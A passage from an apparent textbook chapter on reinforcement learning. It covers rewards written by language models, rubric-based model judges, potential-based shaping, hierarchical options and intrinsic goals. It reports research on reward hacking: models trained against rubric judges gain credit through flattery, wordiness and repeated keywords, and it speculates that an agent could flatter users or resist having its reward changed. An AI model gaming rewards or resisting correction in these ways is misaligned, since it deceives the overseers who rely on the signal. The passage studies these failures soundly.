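5. The system selects the candidate with the highest average score and summarises its recurring failures.
6. GPT-5 uses the summary to reword unclear subtasks and revise the code. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat, for five rounds in total.

In one round, the humanoid robot moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand subtask at 0.5 because the hands were barely touching the box. GPT-5 then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the contact value of whichever hand was touching it less. If the left hand's contact value is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, the average is 0.4 but the smaller value is 0, so the robot gets no reward for moving the box forward.

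Lee and colleagues compared their method with detailed rewards written by people and with Eureka, an earlier method that revises reward code using only numerical statistics. They measured success, which means reaching the final goal, and alignment, which another model, GPT-4.1, rated from 0 to 1 based on how well videos of the behaviour matched the instruction.

| Source of reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
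|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka's humanoid threw the package to the target. With the new method, the humanoid already delivered the package every time while its alignment was only 0.30, and later rounds raised alignment to 0.68. Most of the instruction describes how the package should reach the target, so the package's final position is a poor test of whether the robot followed the instruction. Analysing the videos made the biggest difference, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 on two of the tasks.

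GPT-4.1 provides the alignment ratings, which may be too high if it misses the same things as GPT-5. The code also relies on exact simulator readings that a real building doesn't provide. Training takes a lot of compute too, since five rounds of eight candidates at 10 million steps each come to 400 million steps for a single sentence.

The trained policy never receives that sentence. The language model provides the language, its link to the world and the test of whether the goal has been achieved, and reinforcement learning provides the skill to achieve it. But the policy has learned to do only one thing, not to follow instructions. If the owner wants the package somewhere else, she may have to repeat the whole process.

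### Rubrics and model judges

A language model can also judge the result directly, without writing code. Developers use such judges to reward answers that no program can check, such as medical advice. The judge often works from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights, and decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

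Here w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and s₁ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For example, a rubric for a question about headaches might give 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for clear language. An answer that lists the warning signs clearly but doesn't ask about medication gets 7/10, or 0.7. Like a reward model trained on human comparisons, the judge can assess qualities that nobody could define in code.

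*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such judges can be trusted. It compared several models' judgments of answers to medical and science questions with those of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). "Wrongly credited" counts the criteria that the judge accepted but most of the panel rejected, as a share of all criteria.

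| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The analysed rubrics have about 26 criteria per question, so even 92% agreement leaves about two disputed criteria per answer. The panel is also imperfect, since its members agree with human experts only about as well as the experts agree with one another.

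These figures come from a model that had not yet trained against the judge. Training reinforces whatever the judge credits, including its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this using the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and showed no upward trend.

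Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted something only loosely related to the criterion.

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out, and it is much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving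 something out. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a plausible explanation for the results but haven't shown that it is the cause.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that quality rises and then falls. In its medical experiment, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced this fall to about 16 points. With half the criteria ignored, a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, no longer earns a reward every time.

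Using several judges, like using several reward models, helps only with errors they don't all share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the reward, citing studies in which a single judge's verdicts depended on the order and length of the answers and varied by chance between runs. But many judges may share some biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the weaknesses that training exploits.

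### What comes from text and what comes from reward

A pass-or-fail reward contains no words and carries at most one bit per answer. Language models trained with such rewards can still accept open-ended goals in ordinary language because the words reach the model through its input. In training, the instruction changes from one example to the next, and the reward depends on whether the answer suits the instruction. The model can earn high rewards across all the examples only by following each instruction. Later, a user can give it a new instruction that nobody has a test for, and the model can act on it without receiving any reward.

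This works only if the model already knows what most instructions mean, which it learns from text. A model trained only to predict text might respond to "Write a recipe for tiramisu" with another request, as if continuing a list. It knows the language and may be able to write the recipe, but it doesn't reliably treat the sentence as an instruction. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) had to show such models eight worked examples before testing them on maths questions, because the models could not reliably follow instructions to answer.

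A scalar reward can provide much of the missing disposition. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded models for meeting constraints that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. Some of the models had previously trained only on text (base models), while others had already learned to follow instructions. After training, they scored as follows:

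| Model family | Practised constraints, from base | Practised constraints, from instruction-trained | New constraints, from base | New constraints, from instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The base models did nearly as well on the kinds of constraints they had practised, and better on new ones. The researchers couldn't test them before this training, so the table doesn't show how much they improved. The base models may also have seen instructions in their training text. The text Bansal and colleagues used, for example, includes FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. So these results show that a separate stage of training on instruction examples isn't always necessary, but they don't show that reward can teach instruction following to a model that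 has never seen instructions.

The reward also taught the models to put the checkable constraints ahead of the request itself. One model answered a maths problem about flower prices by repeating the required keywords over and over. The instruction-trained Llama model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for answering the request as a whole, the helpfulness score reached 31.6, but the model scored only 30 on new constraints.

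Outsiders don't know exactly what text commercial models trained on, so they can't easily tell how much comes from text. So in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a story about animals in a zoo or one about teachers in a school. In one experiment, the initial training included problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest, two-step problems in another.

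When these simple problems made up 0.1% or less of the initial training, reinforcement learning failed in the second setting, even though half of the problems used for reinforcement learning were set there. At 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 steps. The models needed only a little initial training on the second setting's vocabulary, but reward could not substitute for that training.

Reinforcement learning can also teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained models on problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on such problems made the models more reliable, but it didn't increase the share they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning used slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 steps, the models could then solve more problems beyond the original range.

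*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that a model can perform every part of a task and still not learn the whole from reward. The task combines two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they change 48213 to 82134 and then to 12134. Three small models were trained to do each operation almost perfectly, but not to combine them. Before reinforcement learning, none of them solved any of 150 combined test problems in 64 attempts at each.

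After reinforcement learning, two of the three models still solved none. When one of these, Qwen3-1.7B, was first given 100 worked examples of combinations, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 6% to 45%. The third model, Gemma, improved from 0% to 48% without these examples. According to the training logs, it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so there was occasionally a success to reward.

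Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can start early in a language model's training. When a model had trained on 4 billion of a planned 50 billion tokens of text, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on school maths from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at that stage failed. On harder competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did.

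These experiments used small models, and all except those of Pyatkin and colleagues concerned calculation rather than instructions in general. But they suggest that a model gets language, the link from words to concepts and some initial competence from text, and that reward makes it more disposed to follow instructions and builds on what it can already sometimes do.

### Silver and Sutton's two-level proposal

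In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards that depend on people judging an action before seeing its consequences. They argue that an agent rewarded this way can't discover strategies its judges don't appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the environment and can include people's reports of how things turned out. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could depend on whether people who ate the cake found it tasty, rather than on an expert's assessment of the recipe.

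Both also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, but here they accept that maximising one fixed signal does not seem to give a general assistant that users can steer. They sketch a two-level solution. At the lower level, the user states a goal, a neural network selects and combines measured signals into a scalar reward, and the agent learns from experience how to increase that reward. The network might use heart rate, sleep duration and number of steps for "improve my fitness", or exam results for "help me learn Spanish". At the upper level, the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals.

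Suppose the network first scores each day by adding the user's steps, in thousands, to their hours of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep scores 26, and one with 10,000 steps and 8 hours scores 18, so the agent urges the user to walk more and sleep less. When the user reports being exhausted, the network reduces the weight on steps to a tenth. The two days now score 8 and 9, so the agent starts recommending more sleep. One comment from the user has redirected a large amount of learning. Reward Design Agent does something similar in a simulator, using a model's comments on videos instead of user feedback.

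The proposal doesn't explain how the network learns which signals fit which aim. A language model could probably make a sensible first guess, since much has been written about fitness and heart rates. But some aims, such as "help me be a better friend", have no obvious signal. A signal can also improve without the person getting any closer to the aim. For example, some medicines lower a person's heart rate without making them fitter.

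It also leaves open how the network should interpret the feedback. If the user reports once a day whether they are satisfied, the network gets at most 365 bits a year, and a bad report doesn't show which signal was at fault, which is another credit assignment problem, over signals instead of actions. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall reward. In that case, the agent may learn to make the user report satisfaction, perhaps through flattery, instead of making them fitter.

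Silver and Sutton expect that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent that makes paperclips has its reward changed in response to signs of human concern, before it uses up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. As with the remedies of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, people have to notice the problem while they can still fix it, which is easier when the harm is lost sleep than when it is an injury. The proposal also assumes that the agent won't resist having its reward changed, and that it will pursue the user's fitness rather than the readings used to measure it.

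## How sub-goals serve a given goal

Suppose the courier has to make ten choices in a row, each among four directions, and only one sequence earns a reward. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a courier that picks at random needs that many tries on average. Now suppose it can tell when its first five choices were right, and it remembers them. It then needs 4⁵ = 1,024 tries on average for the first half and another 1,024 for the second, or 2,048 in total.

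The courier needs both abilities. If it recognises the halfway point but can't repeat the choices that led there, it still has to get all ten right by luck in a single try. The position of the sub-goal also matters:

| Sub-goals after choice | Average tries |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 65,552 |
| 5 | 2,048 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 80 |
| Every choice | 40 |

The longest stretch without a sub-goal takes most of the tries, so a good sub-goal divides the difficulty roughly evenly. It must also lead on to the goal, though the test for it can be somewhat unreliable. Suppose ten of the 1,024 first halves pass the test, but only one of them leads to the reward. A courier that collects all ten and then tries random second halves from each needs about 13,000 tries. But if only dead ends pass the test, and the courier always continues from one of them, it never finds the reward.

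Few real tasks are this hard, because many routes usually lead to the goal and methods such as Q-learning don't search blindly. But hierarchical methods can bring similar savings in classical planning, where a program works out a plan from a known model. They can exponentially reduce the computation needed to find good plans, as Dietterich notes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

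### Bonuses for progress

A designer can mark a sub-goal by adding a bonus to the reward, but if the bonus is poorly designed, the agent can end up pursuing it instead of the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

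Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle with four positions in a row before the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. The designer then adds 3 for each move to the right, towards the goal. A move right and a move left now give 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

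Potential-based shaping, which stopped the courier from going in and out of room 4 forever, works here too. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is again γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If each position's potential is 3 higher than that of the position to its left, the bicycle gains 3 for moving right and loses 3 for moving left:

| Added reward | Move right | Move left | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
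| 3 for moving right | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Difference in potential | 2 | −4 | −2 |

The same cancellation happens over any run. The additions come to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …, where every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) also proves that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

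The ideal potential is the value function. In the five-room corridor, the potentials are then 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for rooms 1 to 4, and 0 for room 5. Every move to the right earns 0, while moving left from room 3 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171, so the courier learns about a mistake immediately. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need the courier to learn them, but a rough estimate also helps.

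Sub-goals can provide the estimate. In one of the tasks in Klassen's slides, an agent has to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step. If the designer guesses that the whole task takes 100 steps, the potential is −90 with no flags, −70 with one, −50 with two, and so on. Each new flag raises the potential by 20, but the agent can't collect the same flag twice. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on sub-goals can reduce learning time substantially.

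Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value estimates has much the same effect. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with the potentials as its value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Direct shaping instead gives the agent the potential itself as its shaping reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with potential-based shaping on a walking robot. Direct shaping can bring back the earlier problem, because an agent may collect more reward by waiting in a high-potential state than by finishing the task.

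### Managers that set tasks

Shaping helps the courier learn, but the sub-goal exists only in the designer's plan. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) puts the sub-goals inside the agent. It divides a maze into quarters, then divides each quarter the same way, down to single squares. Each area has a Q-learner, called a manager. A manager can order the level below to move to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

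The order becomes part of the sub-manager's state, which makes the sub-manager a small goal-conditioned learner. Two rules govern the system:

- Reward hiding: a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the order, whether or not the order was sensible. If a sub-manager disobeys and happens to achieve what its manager wanted, it gets nothing.
- Information hiding: a manager sees the maze only in as much detail as its own choices require, and doesn't know what orders its own manager has received from above.

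Because of reward hiding, the lower levels can become skilled at moving between areas before the agent has ever found the goal. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but later it learned much faster. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They did little to tune either learner, so the size of the difference isn't very informative.

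The trained system could also make journeys that the current goal didn't require, such as going east from one quarter to another. This is useful if the goal may move, but otherwise the agent has spent time learning to carry out commands it never needs. The division into quarters was also arbitrary, and in at least one square it made the agent go north when south was better.

### Options

Feudal learning ties sub-goals to a map. A more general way to represent a course of action is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define by three components:

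- An initiation set I, which contains the states where the agent may start the option.
- A policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running.
- A termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent reaches.

In their example, "open the door" can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. For a courier that needs the key from room 1, "fetch the key" can start in any room as long as the courier doesn't have the key. The policy is to move left, and β is 1 once the courier has the key and 0 before that.

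An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose among actions and longer options using the same kind of table. If an option o lasts k steps and collects a discounted reward of R, the update is

new Q(s, o) = old Q(s, o) + α × [R + γᵏ × (largest Q where o stops) − old Q(s, o)]

Suppose the courier in the original corridor has the option "go to room 4". After its first run, the entry for moving right from room 4 is 0.5. On the second run, it uses the option from room 1, and the entry for that choice becomes 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.18. With single moves, the reward didn't affect room 1's entry until the fourth run.

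An agent that always finishes an option it has started may miss better opportunities. Sutton, Precup and Singh therefore let the agent interrupt an option when another choice has become better. They also allow options that stop after a set time, even if the agent has achieved nothing.

### Good parts and a poor whole

An agent can perform every part of a task as well as possible and still do the whole task badly. Dietterich's method, MAXQ, shows how. A programmer breaks the task into subtasks and gives each one a rule for when it ends and a reward for how it ends. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask. Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

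- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest return of all policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A recursively optimal policy is one in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

In his example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Each move costs 1. The rooms are connected by an upper door, which is worth −2 because the goal is two moves away, and a lower door, which is worth −6. The subtask "exit" ends at either door, with no preference between them. Suppose the robot is five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one:

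| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The best way to exit is by the lower door, and the best way to continue from there takes six moves. The resulting policy is recursively optimal, but the robot needs nine moves instead of seven. The programmer can fix this by giving "exit" a reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, but has to know or guess these values.

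MAXQ aims for recursive optimality so that the agent can learn each subtask without knowing what comes next, and then reuse it. An "exit" subtask that takes the nearest door works for any goal in the right-hand room. Once the programmer adds −2 and −6, the subtask suits this goal better but may be wrong for the next one.

Ending a subtask under the wrong conditions can cause much worse problems than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room. The "exit" subtask then starts again, and the robot moves between the rooms forever, completing each subtask but never reaching the goal. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments.

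### Finding sub-goals

A person supplied all the sub-goals so far. Agents can also discover sub-goals automatically, and many methods for doing this look for bottlenecks, states that connect otherwise separate regions, like a doorway between two rooms. For instance, an agent can look for states that it often passes through on successful runs but not on failed ones.

A doorway is a useful sub-goal only if the agent can reach it without losing too much reward on the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two rooms connected by a hallway. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the far room, and a reward of −1 for every step in a field between the start and the hallway. An option that takes the shortest path to the hallway goes through the field. When the agent planned with this option, it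 needed more computation to find the best route than when it planned with single moves only.

They propose reward-respecting subtasks instead. While the option runs, the agent collects the same rewards as in the main task, including the penalties. When the option stops, the agent receives the estimated value of the state it has reached, plus a bonus if that state has the desired feature, such as being the hallway. Without the bonus, the subtask would be the same as the main task and the agent would learn nothing new from it. In the two rooms, stopping in the hallway counted as 1. The resulting option took the agent round the field, and planning with it was much faster than planning with single moves.

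The size of the bonus affects which path the option takes. With a bonus weight of 100 and a discount of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the discounted bonus by nearly one point, and the option went straight through the field again. The method also doesn't specify which features should have a subtask. Sutton, Machado and colleagues suggest choosing features whose contribution to value is sometimes high and sometimes low, because the agent can then prepare for when it is high.

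In a larger test with four rooms and unreliable movement, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options and then eigenoptions, which an agent derives from how the states are connected. Planning with single moves was slow at first but ended slightly ahead of planning with any kind of option, although this small lead may not mean much. The options reduced the computation needed to reach a good plan but did not improve the final plan.

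### Options that disappear

Option-critic, the slowest of the four kinds of option in that test, doesn't use sub-goals, so nobody has to decide what a good one is. It starts with a fixed number of random options and adjusts their policies and stopping rules to increase the return. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways the options often collapse, both of which turn the agent into an ordinary flat learner. The options may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may take over the whole task by never stopping.

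*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that single actions are enough to solve any such task optimally, so the return gives the agent no reason to keep its options. The rule for learning when to stop an option adds to this problem, because it can make stopping more likely but never less likely. It subtracts the value of the best available option from the value of the current one, and the result can never be positive. For example, if three options are worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 in some room, the differences are −0.1, 0 and −0.2.

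*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a penalty for switching. A penalty of 0.15 changes the −0.1 for the option worth 0.7 to −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05, so learning now makes that option more likely to continue. The paper reports good performance and longer-lasting options, with switches mainly at intersections. A fixed penalty may be too high in one place and too low in another, so *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) learns one that depends on the state and the current option.

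These remedies assume that longer options help. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested this in the four-room maze that made option-critic well known, by forcing the agent to choose a new option after every step. With a reward of −1 for every move, going from one option to eight reduced the average journey from 963 steps to 123. When the agent instead learned when to stop each option, the same change reduced it from 963 to 117. The benefit of having more options therefore didn't depend on how long they lasted.

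Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in the original settings. Within an option, the agent hardly explores, so in each square it settles on the first action that happened to look good. A typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 60% of squares. Extra options were no better individually, but one could be right where another was wrong. As Liu and Jing added options, the share of squares in which every option was wrong fell from 59% to 4%.

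They then repaired the fault by making the agent choose a random action a tenth of the time during the second half of training. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal, with that exploration switched off for the test:

| Number of options | Original settings | With added exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

An agent with a single option, which is a flat learner, did as well as the original option-critic agent with eight options. This is strong evidence that option-critic's famous success did not come from hierarchy, but it is weak evidence about agents that pursue explicit sub-goals, since option-critic has none.

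### Propose, discard, choose

Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, give sub-goals to an agent that can already pursue goals but fails at distant ones. The agent has learned a goal-conditioned policy and a value function V(s, g) from recordings of a simulated robot arm. The value function indicates how close state s is to goal g.

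This value function becomes less useful as the goal gets farther away. Suppose every step before the goal gives a reward of -1 and the discount is 0.99. Moving from ten steps away to nine raises the true value by 0.91, but moving from 300 steps away to 299 raises it by only 0.05. If the agent's estimates are typically wrong by 0.2, it can tell which way to go in the first case but not in the second. The policy therefore works only for goals within a certain distance, so the method looks for a sub-goal within that distance.

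To learn what sub-goals look like, a separate network trains on the same recordings. It receives a state and a later state from the same recording as the goal, and learns to produce the state a fixed number of steps ahead, or the goal if that comes sooner. The network is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. When the agent acts, the method works like this:

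1. The diffusion model proposes several candidate sub-goals for the current state and the final goal.
2. The agent discards every candidate that the value function rates as too far from the current state.
3. From the rest, it keeps the candidate with the highest value with respect to the final goal.
4. If that candidate is no closer to the goal than the current state, the agent aims for the goal itself.
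5. The policy pursues the chosen target for a fixed number of steps, and the process starts again.

"Factored" in the title means that the network represents a scene as a list of objects, so a sub-goal can change one object and leave the others alone. With three cubes on the table, the diffusion model's sub-goals moved 1.4 cubes on average. When Haramati and colleagues replaced it with a network that gives a single answer, the sub-goals moved nearly all three. If the red cube moves first in some recordings and the blue cube in others, such a network tends to average the two moves and shift both cubes part of the way, which may not match any real next step.

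The following results compare the same agent with and without sub-goals. They also include HIQL, an older two-level method, and IQL, a similar flat method. The figures are success rates, except for the blocks, where they measure how much of the target area the blocks covered.

| Task | With sub-goals | Same agent without | HIQL (two levels) | IQL (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move three cubes, exact positions given | 82.5% | 51.5% | 48.3% | 34.3% |
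| Stack cubes, exact positions given | 43.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Move three cubes, camera images | 64.3% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drawer, window, button and cube, camera images | 61.5% | 53.0% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| Push blocks into place, camera images | 61.4% | 31.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% |

The difference in the fourth row is within the normal variation between training runs. In the third row, the success rate fell from 64.3% to 46.3% without the step that discards unreachable candidates. That step made no difference on the task with the drawer and the window, probably because the proposed sub-goals were already within reach.

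*SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses sub-goals in a different kind of agent, one that plans with a world model. A world model is a network that predicts, in compressed form, what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. The basic planner samples 300 random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted result is most like the goal, and refines them over 30 rounds. As the goal gets further away, 300 sequences cover a rapidly shrinking share of the possible ones, as in the ten-choice example.

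SAGE keeps the world model unchanged and adds two networks. One predicts where the agent should be after about 15 steps, and the other proposes actions for getting there. Cheng and colleagues tested each addition separately on two tasks with goals 150 steps away. In one task the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in the other a robot arm moves a cube.

| Proposed actions | Compared with | T-shaped block | Cube |
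|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Final goal | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| Random | Sub-goal | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| Aimed at the sub-goal | Final goal | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Aimed at the sub-goal | Sub-goal | 64.7% | 67.3% |

In the block task, nearly all of the improvement came from judging actions by the sub-goal. The agent often has to move round to the other side of the block before pushing it. This may not make the scene look any more like the final picture, so a planner that compares everything with that picture rejects the move. On longer robot tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, SAGE raised success from 0% to 48.7% in one set and to 58% in another.

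But good sub-goals don't make up for every other weakness. With a different world model, SAGE raised success from 22.7% to 88% with the cube, but only from 1.3% to 8.7% with the block.

### Hierarchical and flat learners

No ordinary reinforcement learning task strictly requires a hierarchy, because a policy over single actions can always represent the best behaviour. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Discovering Temporal Structure* and add that a fixed set of options, or ready-made skills, may rule out the best behaviour. For example, a robot that relies on one skill for opening doors can fail at a stuck door, while a more flexible policy could learn to push and jiggle it.

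The case for hierarchy is that it can reduce the experience and computation an agent needs to learn. Sub-goals can guide exploration, carry credit across many steps at once and provide skills that the agent can reuse in other tasks. But finding the hierarchy also takes experience and computation, and a poor one slows the agent down. If the agent will face only one task, it may never save as much as it used to find the hierarchy, but savings can add up over many related tasks.

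Several of the results favor flat learners. The older two-level method, HIQL, did worse than flat IQL at stacking cubes and in the scene with the drawer. In the experiments of Hyeon and colleagues, a flat agent did best with two cubes. Adding a second level therefore doesn't always improve performance, but the agents often differ in other ways too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the sub-goals.

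The experiments of Haramati and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues isolate the effect of sub-goals, since the policy or the world model is the same with and without them. In both, the benefit depends on how far away the goal is. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with the goal 25 steps away, the basic planner succeeded with the T-shaped block 89.3% of the time. SAGE reached 94% without sub-goals, because the goal was near enough to aim for directly. With camera images, Haramati and colleagues' agent moved a single cube successfully 94.5% of the time with sub-goals and 91.5% without, a difference too small to matter. With four cubes, one more than in training, it succeeded 38.3% of the time with sub-goals and 11.5% without.

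So sub-goals are most useful when the goal is too far away for the agent's own estimates to guide it there. A better flat learner's estimates would work over longer distances, so some tasks that now need sub-goals would no longer need them. But the ten-choice example suggests that there will always be harder tasks that do, at least for agents that have to search.

Both methods also learned their sub-goals from recordings in which a robot had already passed through useful intermediate states. The robot didn't have to be pursuing the goal in these recordings, and in the blocks task it was pushing at random. But a courier that has never left room 3 has no recording of the key in room 1, so neither method would propose fetching the key.

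## Agents that propose their own goals and sub-goals

A courier that has never left room 3 could still find the key if it practised reaching other rooms before anyone asked it to. The courier can have the goal "get to room 1" for two reasons. It may know that the key is in room 1 and need it for a delivery, which makes the goal a sub-goal that becomes pointless if the owner cancels the delivery. Or it may have set itself the goal to get better at reaching room 1, in which case the goal is useful only until the courier has mastered the route.

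Colas and colleagues draw the same line. They don't count methods that discover options as self-directed, because someone else still supplies the top-level goal.

### Rewards the agent computes for itself

While the courier practises, its owner gives it no reward, so it has to compute its own. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic, and Colas and colleagues distinguish two families of them.

Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent observes with what it already knows or expects. For example, an agent can reward itself for novelty with 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has visited the state. The courier gets 0.1 for its hundredth visit to room 3 and 1 for its first visit to room 1. The agent doesn't need a goal description to compute this bonus. Designers often add such a bonus to an ordinary reward that the agent rarely receives.

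Competence-based rewards are for achieving goals that the agent has set itself, so they require a description of the goal and a way to test whether the agent has achieved it. In both families the reward is still a single number, and the designer usually chooses the rule that produces it.

### Learning progress

An agent that sets its own goals can waste most of its time on ones that are too easy or too hard. Learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal, helps it avoid both. Suppose the courier has three goals and compares its latest attempts with earlier ones:

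| Goal | Earlier success | Latest success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach room 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reach the roof, which has no ramp | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Fetch the key | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The courier chooses the key because practice has recently doubled its success with that goal and will probably raise it further. Practice can't improve a success rate of 100%, and no amount of it will get the courier to the roof.

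A simpler rule would choose goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those with a success rate between 10% and 90%. It would also choose the key, but it can choose goals whose outcome depends only on chance. If a lift stops at the right floor half the time whatever the courier does, the success rate of "take the lift to floor 2" will stay at 50%, and the rule will keep choosing that goal. Learning progress on the goal is 0, so an agent that chose goals by learning progress and knew the true success rates would not choose it.

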